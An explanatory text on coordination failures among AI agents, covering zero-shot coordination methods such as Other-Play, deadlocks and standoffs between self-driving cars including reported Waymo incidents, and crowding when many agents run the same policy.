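Finding the best joint policy exactly is practical only for very small tasks. Suppose a retailer chooses between two order sizes each week and then sees one of two demand levels. Over ten weeks, it can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different histories before placing an order. A policy specifies an order for each history, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits. An eleventh week more than squares that number. If a factory faces the same choices, each of its policies can also be paired with each of the retailer's. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that such problems are NEXP-complete even for two agents, which means no algorithm can solve all of them in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

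Developers let agents improve by trial and error until they score well. Usually many joint policies would score equally well, and the one a training run finds depends on chance.

### Private conventions

In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, each agent has two actions, and both get 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. Independent learners quickly learned to match in every one of 100 trials, settling on each of the two ways to match about half the time. But if an agent from one trial met an agent from another, they would match only half the time and average 5.

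This is the difference between self-play and cross-play. In self-play, agents train together and then take the test with the same partners. In cross-play, researchers exchange partners between separate training runs. If one run produced the policies π₁ and π₂ for two roles, and another run produced ρ₁ and ρ₂, the cross-play score is

½[*J*(π₁, ρ₂) + *J*(ρ₁, π₂)]

The agents in the matching game score 10 in self-play and an expected 5 in cross-play, because each training run produces a convention that agents from other runs may not share.

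In an example from Ni and colleagues, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 that is hidden from Bob and takes one of four actions, A to D. Bob sees her action and guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and either player can pass for 0. One pair learns to use A, B, C and D for 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another pair learns the same code except that C stands for 2 and B for 3. If the first Bob plays with the second Alice, he misreads two of the four numbers and averages 0 instead of 1. If Alice and Bob each used a code drawn at random from the 24 that give each number its own action, Bob would be right a quarter of the time and average -0.5, which is worse for both players than passing every round.

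Two cars that trained together could, for example, develop such a code from a brief touch of the brakes, which a car from another company would interpret only as slowing down.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues formulated this as a research problem in 2020 and called it zero-shot coordination. The parties can agree on a learning algorithm, but each must implement and run it alone. They cannot let their agents practise together or agree on random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in training. The goal is an algorithm whose agents do well in cross-play the first time they meet.

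### Making arbitrary signals stop paying

Hu and colleagues' solution, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on differences that have no meaning in the task. Researchers have tested it mostly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another limited hints about colour and number.

1. The designers list the game's symmetries, meaning the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Hanabi has five colours that all work alike, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to relabel them.
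2. At the start of each training game, the software draws a relabelling at random for each agent. Agent 1 may see blue cards as red while agent 2 sees them as green.
3. The agents play, and the software translates every observation and action through each agent's own relabelling.
4. The agents update their policies from the shared reward. If agent 1 uses a blue hint to mean "play this card", agent 2 sees that hint as blue too in only one game out of five on average. The signal rarely pays, so the agents don't learn it.

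Signals that relabelling doesn't change, such as those based on the numbers on the cards, still earn reward. In effect, each agent maximises its average score when paired with every relabelled version of its own policy. In the charging-point example, self-play would teach each pair of robots to use a particular red point. Other-Play would shuffle the identical red points, so the robots would learn to meet at the slightly less valuable blue one.

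Muglich and colleagues compared a newer method with Other-Play, using five separately trained agents for each approach. The agents' scores, out of a possible 25, show how specific the conventions learned in self-play are to agents that trained together.

| Training in Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play (mean) | Cross-play (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-Play, 120 colour relabellings | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
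| Other-Play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

Self-play agents scored nearly full marks with their own partners, but at least half of their pairings with separately trained agents (cross-play) scored almost nothing. Other-Play doubled the mean cross-play score and lowered the self-play score by only 0.23 points. A gap of 15 points remained between the two, so arbitrary colour signals can't have been the only problem. Two teams can also develop strategies that differ in more than their labels.

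The newer method, in the last row, looks for expected return symmetries, which are relabellings that turn one high-scoring policy into another, even if they don't preserve the rules of the game. Each agent first trains six policies by self-play. The software then picks 64 random swaps of two actions and, for each swap, learns how to relabel the observations so that the six policies still score well. The agent keeps the 11 best relabellings and uses them for Other-Play. Nobody has to supply a list of symmetries, and the agent learns to work with a wider range of partners. Five agents per method is a small sample, but the rise from 8.61 to 21.64 is far larger than the reported margins of error.

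Relabelling cannot resolve every tie. When agents choose among three levers and try to match over two rounds, Other-Play finds the same solution as in the earlier example of three radio channels. With two levers it fails, because no relabelling turns the habit of staying after a match into the habit of switching. This is the difficulty that Goyal and Janssen raised about precedents.

Off-belief learning, which Hu and other colleagues introduced in 2021, removes arbitrary signals and doesn't need a list of symmetries. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as training a new policy on the assumption that a fixed reference policy took all earlier actions and the new policy will take all later ones. If the reference policy acts at random, a hint that a card is blue means only that the card is blue, because a random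 player could not have meant anything more. This works well where actions have a literal meaning, but in the lever game they have none. A random partner's last choice reveals nothing about its next one, and according to Muglich and colleagues the agents end up choosing at random themselves.

### Unfamiliar situations

Agents can get a low cross-play score even when their conventions do not clash. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *OvercookedV2* with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons, which turns on a numbered light bulb. Bob can always work out the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so he needs no agreement with Alice. Yet Bobs trained in self-play failed with new partners, because they had seen only the few bulbs that their own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got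 a perfect score with everyone. By the substitution test, this failure looks more like individual error than miscoordination, since a competent Bob can identify the animal with any Alice.

The researchers suspected the same weakness in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen that many earlier studies had used to measure coordination. They trained ten pairs of agents by ordinary self-play, and ten more pairs that began each practice game from a situation that had come up when agents from different runs played together. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions. In a kitchen where each agent depends on the other for supplies, the new starting situations raised cross-play scores from 138 to 193, while self-play scores were about 200. In a larger kitchen, cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140.

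Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in the old game came from too little variety in training. Their evidence is stronger for some kitchens than for others. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell only from 118 to 71. The experiment also does more to explain the problem than to solve it, because developers of agents that will meet as strangers cannot collect practice situations from those meetings in advance.

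OvercookedV2, their replacement, makes it harder for agents to succeed without coordinating. Only one agent can see which recipe the customer wants, and wrong deliveries can lose points. In the "grounded" kitchen, the informed agent can give up points to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. The "test-time" kitchen has no button, but both agents learn whether a delivery succeeded, so they can work out a code as they play. In the "demo" kitchen, the partner has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the informed agent uses. The table gives mean scores for the simpler version of each kitchen. The Fictitious Co-Play method trains one agent to work with a collection of self-play agents, including versions saved early in their training.

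| Kitchen | Self-play agents, own partners | Self-play agents, cross-play | Varied starts, cross-play | Other-Play, cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 154 | -55 | -17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-time | 145 | -81 | -55 | -3 | 6 |
| Demo | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Scores varied widely between pairings, but no method came close to what self-play agents achieve with their own partners. In the demo kitchen, varied starting situations closed more than half the gap, a partial exception to the researchers' claim that varied experience is not enough.

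Muglich and colleagues also tried their learned relabellings in the grounded kitchen. Mean cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, while self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two shrank from about 155 to 12, mainly because the agents had become much worse with their own partners. A small gap is therefore a poor measure of success unless the cross-play score is also high.

Another weakness of most of these tests is that the "strangers" come from one team's code and differ only in their random seeds, whereas agents from two companies would also differ in many details of programming. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They built 22 variants of Other-Play by changing the type of neural network, the learning rate schedule and other settings, and trained each with eight seeds in the cooperative game Yokai. They discarded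 11 variants that played too badly even in self-play. Among the rest, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, a difference well within the margin of error.

This supports the usual test, though it covers one game and one coordination method, and a single team wrote all the variants. The variants also left out how agents are shown their surroundings, which mattered in another study. When Benintendi and colleagues tested Other-Play in the demo kitchen, they showed each agent its surroundings from its own position, whereas Gessler and colleagues had used a fixed map of the kitchen. Cross-play averaged 116.8, compared with 47 in Gessler and colleagues' study. With the fixed map, the agents had developed conventions about particular positions, which relabelling the ingredients did not prevent. Two companies that both follow the published description of Other-Play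 could easily choose different views for their agents.

### Settling on a plan during play

Agents trained to avoid arbitrary habits have no basis for choosing between identical options. Benintendi and colleagues isolate this problem in a game where two agents must pick the same card out of five. The agents have seven rounds to deliberate before each chooses privately. Self-play agents always succeed with the partners they trained with but do no better than chance (20%) with strangers. Other-Play agents perform at chance with both.

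The researchers' method, MATE, sends each agent a map of how strongly its partner's neural network attended to each part of the scene one step earlier. Training rewards the agents for directing their attention to relevant objects and for anticipating what the partner will attend to next. Over the seven rounds, their attention converges on one card. MATE agents picked the same card 87% of the time with familiar partners and 82% with unfamiliar ones. Without the exchange of maps, or without the training that ties attention to objects, they did no better than chance.

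The comparison in the card game is somewhat lopsided, since agents without the maps could not observe their partner and had no way to coordinate. The demo kitchen is a fairer test because every agent can watch its partner work. MATE scored 132.2 in cross-play there, against 116.8 for Other-Play and 125.3 for ordinary self-play with more randomness in the agents' choices. Given the margins of error, its lead over self-play is uncertain. MATE also requires both agents to transmit their attention in a common format, which is itself a convention that their makers would have to agree on.

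An agent can also learn its partner's convention by watching. In the game with Alice's codes, Bob learns the true number after each of 16 rounds, so he has time to work out the code. Ni and colleagues sorted practice partners into groups that played well together, trained a specialist for each group, and had Bob select the specialist that best matched Alice's play. A single Bob trained with all the partners did about as well when there were few of them, but fell behind as their number grew because it had drifted towards a compromise policy that suited none of them particularly well.

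Two agents can also fail to coordinate when both are adaptable. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, tested this in a simulated workshop where two agents build an object with a series of tools and can choose between five ways of doing it. When all five ways earned the same reward, agents trained with one earlier method scored 87.6 out of 100 with partners that always used the same way, but 8.6 with partners that could adapt to several. Sriraman and colleagues attribute such collapses to deadlock, in which both agents repeat non-committal actions. Another earlier method, Fictitious Co-Play, still scored 82.7 with the adaptable partners.

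ConventionPlay trains an agent with some partners that follow a single convention and others that can adapt to a limited selection of them. The agent learns to try a high-reward convention first and to switch to its partner's if the partner doesn't follow. When the five ways of building the object earned different rewards, it scored 53.7 with adaptable partners, compared with 14.5 for the best earlier method. It wastes some effort with inflexible partners. In a 20-round matching game, the agent spent three to six rounds testing such a partner, while most other methods adopted the partner's convention within one to three. The researchers report a usual loss of 0 to 5%, although in one version of the workshop the agent scored 74.3, compared with 81.3 for a rival method. They also built their test partners from conventions they already knew, and each task had only a handful. On an open road,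 the possible conventions would be much harder to identify, and testing another car's reaction could be dangerous.

### Are real agents strangers?

Agents may not often meet as strangers, because companies can publish their conventions, as governments publish which side of the road to use, and train their agents to follow them. Even zero-shot coordination assumes some contact between the parties. In the version that Wolski and colleagues use, the parties agree beforehand on the learning algorithm. Companies that can agree on an algorithm could presumably also agree on what a blue hint means, or exchange copies of their agents for practice. Nothing in industry prevents these steps, although the research problem excludes them by definition.

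The objection seems right for decisions that somebody can list in advance, such as who goes first on a narrow street. For those, a published rule is likely to take less work and be more reliable than any of these training methods. But agents also learn many conventions that nobody chose, and a company can't publish a convention it doesn't know its agents have. In OvercookedV2, for example, self-play agents signaled the recipe to each other by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, which Gessler and colleagues discovered by watching replays.

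Agents from the same company can also fail to coordinate. Most of the cross-play failures above occurred between agents with the same algorithm, task and code. A company that retrains its ordering agent from scratch therefore risks giving it new private signals that the older agents elsewhere in the supply chain have never encountered. A published rule also does not help an agent that has learned the rule but has never trained in the situation where it must apply it.

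Sriraman and colleagues criticise zero-shot coordination for a different reason, arguing that people settle on conventions through their own history and circumstances and often ignore the solution that a symmetry-based method would select. An agent that will work with people therefore needs to recognise and follow their conventions, including unwritten ones.

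## What happens when two self-driving cars need the same piece of road?

Two drivers who meet at a gap wide enough for one car usually settle who goes first within seconds. One flashes the headlights or edges forward, and the other holds back. A self-driving car has to reach the same result with software that engineers designed mainly for driving among humans.

### How driving software chooses a move

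*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main designs for self-driving systems. A modular system works in stages. Perception software detects nearby vehicles and people from camera and laser data, and prediction software estimates where they will move. Planning software finds a safe path, and control software turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking. An end-to-end system replaces these stages with a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Many systems mix the two designs. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo uses both fast and slow AI models to predict what other road users will do.

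A typical planner compares several possible moves many times a second. It checks each one against the predicted paths of other vehicles, discards any that risk a collision and picks the best of the rest. If nothing else looks safe enough, the car stops. Stopping is usually a good fallback at low speed, because a stationary car rarely hurts anyone.

### How both cars end up waiting

Suppose parked vans leave a single lane open, and two self-driving cars approach from opposite ends. Car A will reach the gap in 4 seconds and car B in 4.6. Each car's estimate of when the other will arrive could be off by a second, so each car goes first only if its planner predicts a lead of at least 2 seconds. Car A is only 0.6 seconds ahead, so it stops short of the gap. Car B is behind, so it stops too.

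The rule makes sense for each car. Without the safety margin, prediction errors could lead both cars to conclude that they would arrive first, and both would enter the gap. But with the margin, neither car goes if their arrival times are too close. If the difference in arrival times is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds, a 2-second margin makes both cars stop in 20% of meetings, and a 1-second margin in 10%.

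Safety margins help explain reported standoffs between self-driving cars from the same company, because they can make both cars stop even when one is clearly ahead. Qi and colleagues attribute these standoffs to the cars' identical strategies. That can't be the whole explanation, because two cars on a real street never observe exactly the same thing, so identical software can act differently in each. Safety margins can also cause standoffs between cars from different companies.

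Once both cars have stopped, each must predict whether the other is about to move. When two human drivers stop like this, one of them usually sets off again soon, so a model trained on human driving might estimate, say, a 30% chance that the other car will move in the next moment. With the payoffs in the earlier narrow-street calculation, going is worthwhile only if that chance is below 1 in 12, so both cars wait. A moment later nothing has changed, so both make the same decision again.

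Some models would lower the 30% as the wait went on. If both cars' estimates fell below 1 in 12 at the same time, both would start, detect each other moving and brake again. But if one started half a second earlier and the other detected it in time, the other would stay put and the standoff would end. Many mutual waits probably end like this after a few seconds, without anybody reporting them.

In some respects, human driving is a poor guide to how other self-driving cars will behave. A person who has sat still for ten seconds is probably giving way, distracted or parked, but a robotaxi may be waiting for the same reason as the car opposite, or for instructions from a remote worker. People also react to small advances, so a driver who edges forward can often get the other to yield. A self-driving car's planning software can use this tactic only if it predicts how the car's own movements will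 affect the other vehicle. If it treats the other vehicle's path as fixed, it may wait for an opening it could have created by edging forward.

Replacing the model of human drivers with a copy of the car's own planner would not help. Car A would predict that car B would wait, so it would drive on. Car B would predict the same about car A, and both would enter the gap.

### Two sets of rules for one ambulance

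Cars can also block a road because they have learned different rules. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, an ambulance approaches two cars from behind on a two-lane road. One car follows US rules, which in the experiment require it to move right, and the other follows Indian rules, which require it to move left.

The researchers had GPT-4 write questions and answers about each country's rules, checked them by hand, and used them to fine-tune (train further) two GPT-3.5 models, one per country. In each simulation, GPT-4 Vision described the road scene in writing for both models. Each model then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A run counted as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. The US and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while GPT-3.5 models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

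Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference, even in a sample as small as forty runs. The 95% confidence intervals are about 62 to 88% for the fine-tuned models and 1 to 17% for the ordinary ones. These intervals depend on the runs being independent, so they would be too narrow if many runs used nearly the same scene.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers trained the incompatible rules into the models. If both models had always obeyed their rules, they would presumably have moved to opposite sides every time. The 77.5% therefore mostly measures how reliably the models followed their training, and is weak evidence of how often real cars disagree. Competing companies in India would all train their cars on Indian rules.

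The experiment also didn't test pairs of models trained on the same country's rules, which is the comparison the substitution test requires. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions can make a model worse at other things, so the trained models might have done badly with any partner. If a US pair and an Indian pair had each cleared the road reliably, the mixed pair's failures would clearly be miscoordination. Miscoordination still seems the most likely explanation, but a comparison with untrained models can't confirm it.

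GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. A current model might do better if it could watch the other car's first move and adjust its own. It would probably do no better if both cars had to choose at the same time, because being more capable would not help it predict which rule a stranger has learned. The researchers published their code, so others can check this with newer models. They also caution that the experiment is simple and may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. For example, a real car that starts to move left can still change course halfway.

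### Searching simulations for deadlocks

Cheng and colleagues put several cars with the same driving software into a simulator and searched for situations in which the cars deadlocked, a failure that nobody had trained into them.

In one definition of deadlock, an arrow runs from one car to another whenever the first is waiting for the second to move. If the arrows form a closed loop, the cars in the loop are deadlocked. With two cars, that means each is waiting for the other. A car stuck behind a broken-down lorry is not in a deadlock, because the lorry isn't waiting for the car.

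The simulator shows how cars move but not what they are waiting for, so the researchers' software has to infer the arrows. It draws an arrow from car A to car B if A has barely moved for 5 seconds and the path A seemed to be following before it stopped conflicts with B's predicted path.

Deadlocks are rare in randomly generated traffic, so the search steers towards them:

1. The software runs a scenario in which up to about six cars have to cross, merge or turn in the same area.
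2. If no deadlock occurs, it scores the scenario by how often the cars' paths cross and how close together in time the cars reach a crossing point.
3. It changes the scenario to raise the competition for space, either by shifting the cars' starting times so that two of them arrive together or by changing their routes.
4. It keeps the more promising scenarios and repeats the process for two hours.

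The researchers tested two research systems, Roach and OpenCDA. Roach is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and OpenCDA is a modular system whose cars can exchange messages and cooperate. They tested both at an intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. The table gives totals for the four locations, averaged over five repetitions of each search. After the searches, people reviewed recordings of the suspected deadlocks.

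| Software | Search | Suspected deadlocks | Confirmed by reviewers | Confirmed per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random scenarios | 7.6 | 5.4 | about 1 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 | about 12 |
| OpenCDA | Random scenarios | 38.0 | 21.8 | about 4 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 | about 12 |

The last column is estimated from average running times. STCLocker takes 71 seconds per scenario, so it runs about 100 scenarios in two hours at each location, while the random search takes 57 seconds and runs about 127. Even the random search's figures are not rates for ordinary roads, where six cars with the same software seldom meet at one junction.

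The experiment supports the idea that close arrival times cause mutual waiting. When the researchers removed the step that makes cars arrive together, suspected deadlocks fell from 65.4 to 37.4 for Roach and from 122.8 to 99.4 for OpenCDA. The simulator gave every car the exact positions of the others, so faulty sensors did not cause the waiting.

In one deadlock, on the motorway merge, an OpenCDA car slowed down to join a line of vehicles led by another. Their predicted paths conflicted, so the leader slowed down to avoid the joining car, and both got stuck even though they could exchange messages. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's fixed rules for cooperation are too sensitive to the order in which the cars make their decisions.

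The paper also concludes that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA, because STCLocker found about half as many suspected deadlocks with Roach. But the numbers of confirmed deadlocks are almost equal, at 46.4 and 48.2. The random scenarios support the conclusion better, since OpenCDA had about four times as many confirmed deadlocks as Roach there.

Cheng and colleagues did not change the cars' partners, so they did not carry out a full substitution test. But their definition of deadlock helps separate coordination failures from individual errors, because every car in a loop must be waiting for another car in it. They found relatively few deadlocks in the roundabout, and suggest that both systems handled roundabouts so badly that cars often got stuck on their own, which the definition does not count as deadlock.

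The researchers also tried a simple timer that reported a deadlock whenever cars stood still for too long. Reviewers confirmed only 46% of its reports for Roach and 20% for OpenCDA, which suggests that standing still is weak evidence of a deadlock, both in a simulator and on a street. They confirmed 68% and 40% of the full method's reports, so most of its reports for OpenCDA were still wrong.

### Three incidents with Waymo cars

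Three widely reported incidents involved only cars that Waymo owns and operates, so they are good candidates for examples of miscoordination between agents with the same objective. The incidents seem to have quite different causes.

The earliest case was in a San Francisco car park where Waymo robotaxis wait between rides. The cars began honking at one another on 28 July 2024, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024), a neighbour complained that the noise came at all hours and often woke him. Waymo said at the time that it had found the cause and was working on a fix.

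IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* reports that Waymo said it had programmed its cars to honk if another car reversed too close to them, to prevent low-speed collisions. It had not expected this to happen so often in its own car park. NewsNation reports that residents still heard honking after at least two software updates. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo director, later announced that the cars had stopped. He was speaking on a livestream that a neighbour had set up to record the noise.

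With Waymo's explanation, we can apply the substitution test, at least as a thought experiment. If a human driver reverses towards a Waymo car, the horn may warn someone who hasn't seen it. If a Waymo car reverses towards a car without the horn feature, it can park in silence. Honking and reversing therefore each work with a different partner, and make pointless noise only in combination. The incident counts as miscoordination only if the cars' objective included keeping quiet. The cars apparently parked without hitting one another, so if their objective covered only safe parking, they achieved it, and the fault lay in an objective that ignored the neighbours.

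On 6 December 2025, a TikTok user posted a video of three Waymo cars blocking a dead-end street in San Francisco. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that two of them had hit each other and stopped moving, and that a third then arrived and waited for the road to clear. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said the two cars made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that staff later drove the cars back to the depot manually.

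This probably wasn't a deadlock as Cheng and colleagues define it, although people called it a standoff. The third car was waiting for the other two, but they had stopped after a collision and weren't waiting for it. A car that waits to be checked after a collision would do so whatever the other vehicle was, and the third car would have stopped behind any obstruction.

The collision itself is harder to classify because Waymo's statement fits two explanations. Each car may have made a reasonable turn that depended on the other staying out of the way, which would be miscoordination. Or one car may have misjudged a distance and would have hit a parked van just as easily, which would be individual error.

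Even less is known about the Miami Beach standoff, which news outlets reported in August 2026. According to Miami New Times, the person who filmed the two stopped cars near Fifth Street and Alton Road thought both were trying to turn. Waymo did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions.

The cars may have been waiting for each other until a small difference in timing let one of them go. But a pedestrian outside the frame could have held up one of the cars, or a remote worker could have intervened. A video doesn't show what either car's software predicted, or what it would have done if it had met a different car. Waymo could find out by replaying the cars' recorded data in a simulator, with a human-like driver in place of one car. If the remaining car then drove on promptly, and the other car did too when the roles were reversed, the original failure would be miscoordination.

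### Cars from different companies

Cars from different companies may have different safety margins, prediction models and driving habits. In October 2026, a bystander in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo, a Zoox (from Amazon's robotaxi company) and a Cybercab (Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi) meeting on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. *Video Captures 3 Cybertaxis in Texas Behaving Like Human Drivers*, on the website of the radio station 610 KONA, dates the encounter to 25 October, a weekend when a Formula 1 race had brought extra robotaxis onto the streets.

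The Chinese-language World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes the video. The Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car, and the Waymo had taken the open lane when the Zoox came towards it. The Zoox reversed little by little until a parked vehicle blocked it. The Waymo kept following it, although there seemed to be enough space to drive past. The video ends before the cars get free.

One commenter suggested that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its rear and was following it as it would any car ahead. Zoox's vehicle does look the same at both ends, and Business Standard's *Zoox vs Tesla* quotes the company's description of it as having "no front or back". If the commenter was right, each time the Zoox reversed to make room, the Waymo's software would have treated it as a car pulling away and closed the gap. This is only a guess, but it illustrates how a prediction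 model based on ordinary cars could cause a blockage when another car tries to give way.

Even then, the failure might not be miscoordination. Suppose the Waymo would have driven past an ordinary car that reversed in the same way, and the Zoox would have got through if the oncoming car had used the space it left. The failure would then pass the substitution test. But a suitable partner, as defined earlier, is a competent one of the kind the agent ordinarily meets. If Zoox vehicles are now a regular part of Austin's traffic, a car that can't tell which way they are facing has a fault of its own.

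Other encounters go well. Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes clips Tesla has released of its robotaxis braking for competitors. In one, a Tesla stops completely while a Waymo makes a wide right turn partly into the Tesla's lane. In another, at night, a Tesla brakes for an Avride robotaxi that pulls in close from the right. In both clips one car yields and the other continues, as successful coordination requires. But Tesla chose the clips to promote its safety record, so they don't show how often such encounters end well.

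### How rare are these failures?

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by July 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Three widely reported incidents in that distance would be one every 90 million miles. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because this counts only incidents with popular videos. Most short standoffs have no onlookers, and those that end without contact don't appear in crash statistics.

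A useful rate would also divide the number of standoffs by the number of times two robotaxis needed the same piece of road at about the same moment, not by miles driven. Operators could calculate this from their recordings, but neither number can be worked out from total mileage. Some official counts of stoppages exist, but they cover other causes. For example, SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

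Even if the failure rate per meeting stays the same, the number of failures will grow faster than the number of cars. If robotaxis are 1% of the vehicles in a district and all vehicles meet at random, one meeting in 10,000 is between two robotaxis. At 10%, it's one in 100. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, makes a related point in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. He says that once a company has about a hundred cars, it can no longer ignore problems that used to be too rare to matter.

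The Next Web also gives fleet sizes for Texas, where Waymo has 577 robotaxis and Tesla has 42. If these cars met at random, about 87% of meetings would be between two Waymos and about 13% between a Waymo and a Tesla. The cars are actually spread over several cities, and Waymo's gather at its depots, so meetings between two Waymos are probably even more common. For now, two robotaxis in a standoff are therefore most likely to be running the same software.

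## What goes wrong when many agents run the same policy?

Crowding happens when a choice that suits one agent overloads a road, a depot or a support line because many copies make it at once. Suppose a side street would save a robotaxi five minutes and has room for 60 cars in the next 15 minutes. A single robotaxi that takes it arrives early. But if 100 robotaxis have the same map and the same rule for choosing a route, they all turn into the side street, it jams, and they all arrive late.

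If the cars' shared objective is to minimise their total delay, the best plan is for 60 to take the side street and 40 to take the main road. There are more than 10²⁸ ways to pick the 60, all equally good, so, as with the two cars in the narrow street, a car can't work out from the objective alone what it should do.

### Why correlated choices overload a resource

If each of *N* agents independently uses a resource with probability *p*, total demand averages *Np*. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is *Np*(1 - *p*). Now let any two agents' choices have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if neither choice carries information about the other and 1 if the two always match. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the variance for this case by adding *rp*(1 - *p*) for each of the *N*(*N* - 1) ordered pairs of agents:

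Variance of total demand = *Np*(1 - *p*)[1 + (*N* - 1)*r*]

With 100 agents and a *p* of 0.5, demand averages 50. At *r* = 0, the variance is 25, so the standard deviation (its square root, roughly the typical distance from the mean) is 5. At *r* = 0.1, the term in square brackets is 10.9, so the variance is 272.5 and the standard deviation is about 16.5. A correlation this small would be hard to notice between any two agents, but it more than triples the swings in total demand from all 100.

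A resource with a capacity of 60 has room for 10 more agents than the average demand. For independent agents, that margin is two standard deviations, and demand exceeds capacity in about 1.8% of rounds. At *r* = 0.1, the margin is only 0.6 standard deviations, and demand exceeds capacity in about 26% of rounds if total demand roughly follows a bell curve.

| Agents | Capacity | Correlation | Standard deviation | Rounds with an overload |
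|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 5 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 60 | 0.1 | 16.5 | about 26% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 15.8 | almost none |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.1 | 159 | about 26% |

Planners often rely on large numbers of agents to smooth out demand, which works when the agents act independently. With ten times as many independent agents, the standard deviation of demand falls from 5% of the fleet to 1.6%. If the agents' demands have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about 16% however large the fleet becomes, so expanding the fleet and the depot in proportion doesn't make overloads less frequent.

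The correlation alone does not determine how often the resource overloads. Suppose a shared signal makes all 100 agents do the same thing in one round out of ten, and they choose independently in the other nine. The correlation is again 0.1 and the standard deviation 16.5, but demand exceeds 60 in only 6.6% of rounds. All 100 agents turn up in about three quarters of those overloads. An operator that counted overloads without measuring their size would think this fleet much safer than the one in the table until all the cars arrived at once.

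Agents can leave a bigger margin by using the resource less often. With a correlation of 0.1, however, *p* would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.29 to bring overloads back down to 1.8% (again assuming a bell curve), which would leave more than half of the resource unused on average.

Cars that run the same software act alike when they receive similar inputs. Inputs usually differ between districts, but when a concert ends or a power station fails, hundreds of cars receive the same input at once, so their actions are most correlated when the roads have the least spare capacity.

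### An experiment with language models

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur described a crowding problem named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. An evening there is enjoyable only if the bar isn't too full, and everyone has to decide separately whether to go. Mori and Johnson tested a version of this problem on language models. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each, three or four agents decided every round whether to use a resource with room for one or two.

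An agent scored +1 if it went and there was room, or if it stayed away and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it scored -1. The agents could not communicate, but each knew the capacity, the number of players and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. The prompt could give an agent a personality, such as cautious or optimistic. The researchers compared small models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) with large ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Newer models have since replaced all six.

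When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the large models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and the small ones in 53.8%. Four agents that each tossed a coin would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson argue that the models reason alike from the same history, so their choices synchronise, and that more capable models may synchronise more strongly.

Their measurements give little support to the claim about synchronisation. In another set of runs, three agents with the same personality shared a resource with room for one. The last column below shows how often agents choosing independently would have to try to use the resource to match the observed overload rate.

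| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with an overload | Matching rate for independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% | 33% |
| Contrarian | 70% | 64% |
| Trend-following | 81% | 72% |
| Optimistic | 89% | 79% |

Agents that each go too often can therefore produce all of these overloads without any synchronisation. The researchers also calculated a diversity score from the correlations between agents, which runs from 1 (always in step) to 3 (uncorrelated). The four groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while a control group of coin-tossers scored 2.80, so the models were no more in step than would be expected by chance. Mori and Johnson rightly reply that agents which go almost every time behave almost identically whatever their correlation. But this means that the agents crowded because they all leaned the same way. The variance formula doesn't describe that, because correlation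 widens the swings around an average, and here the average itself was too high.

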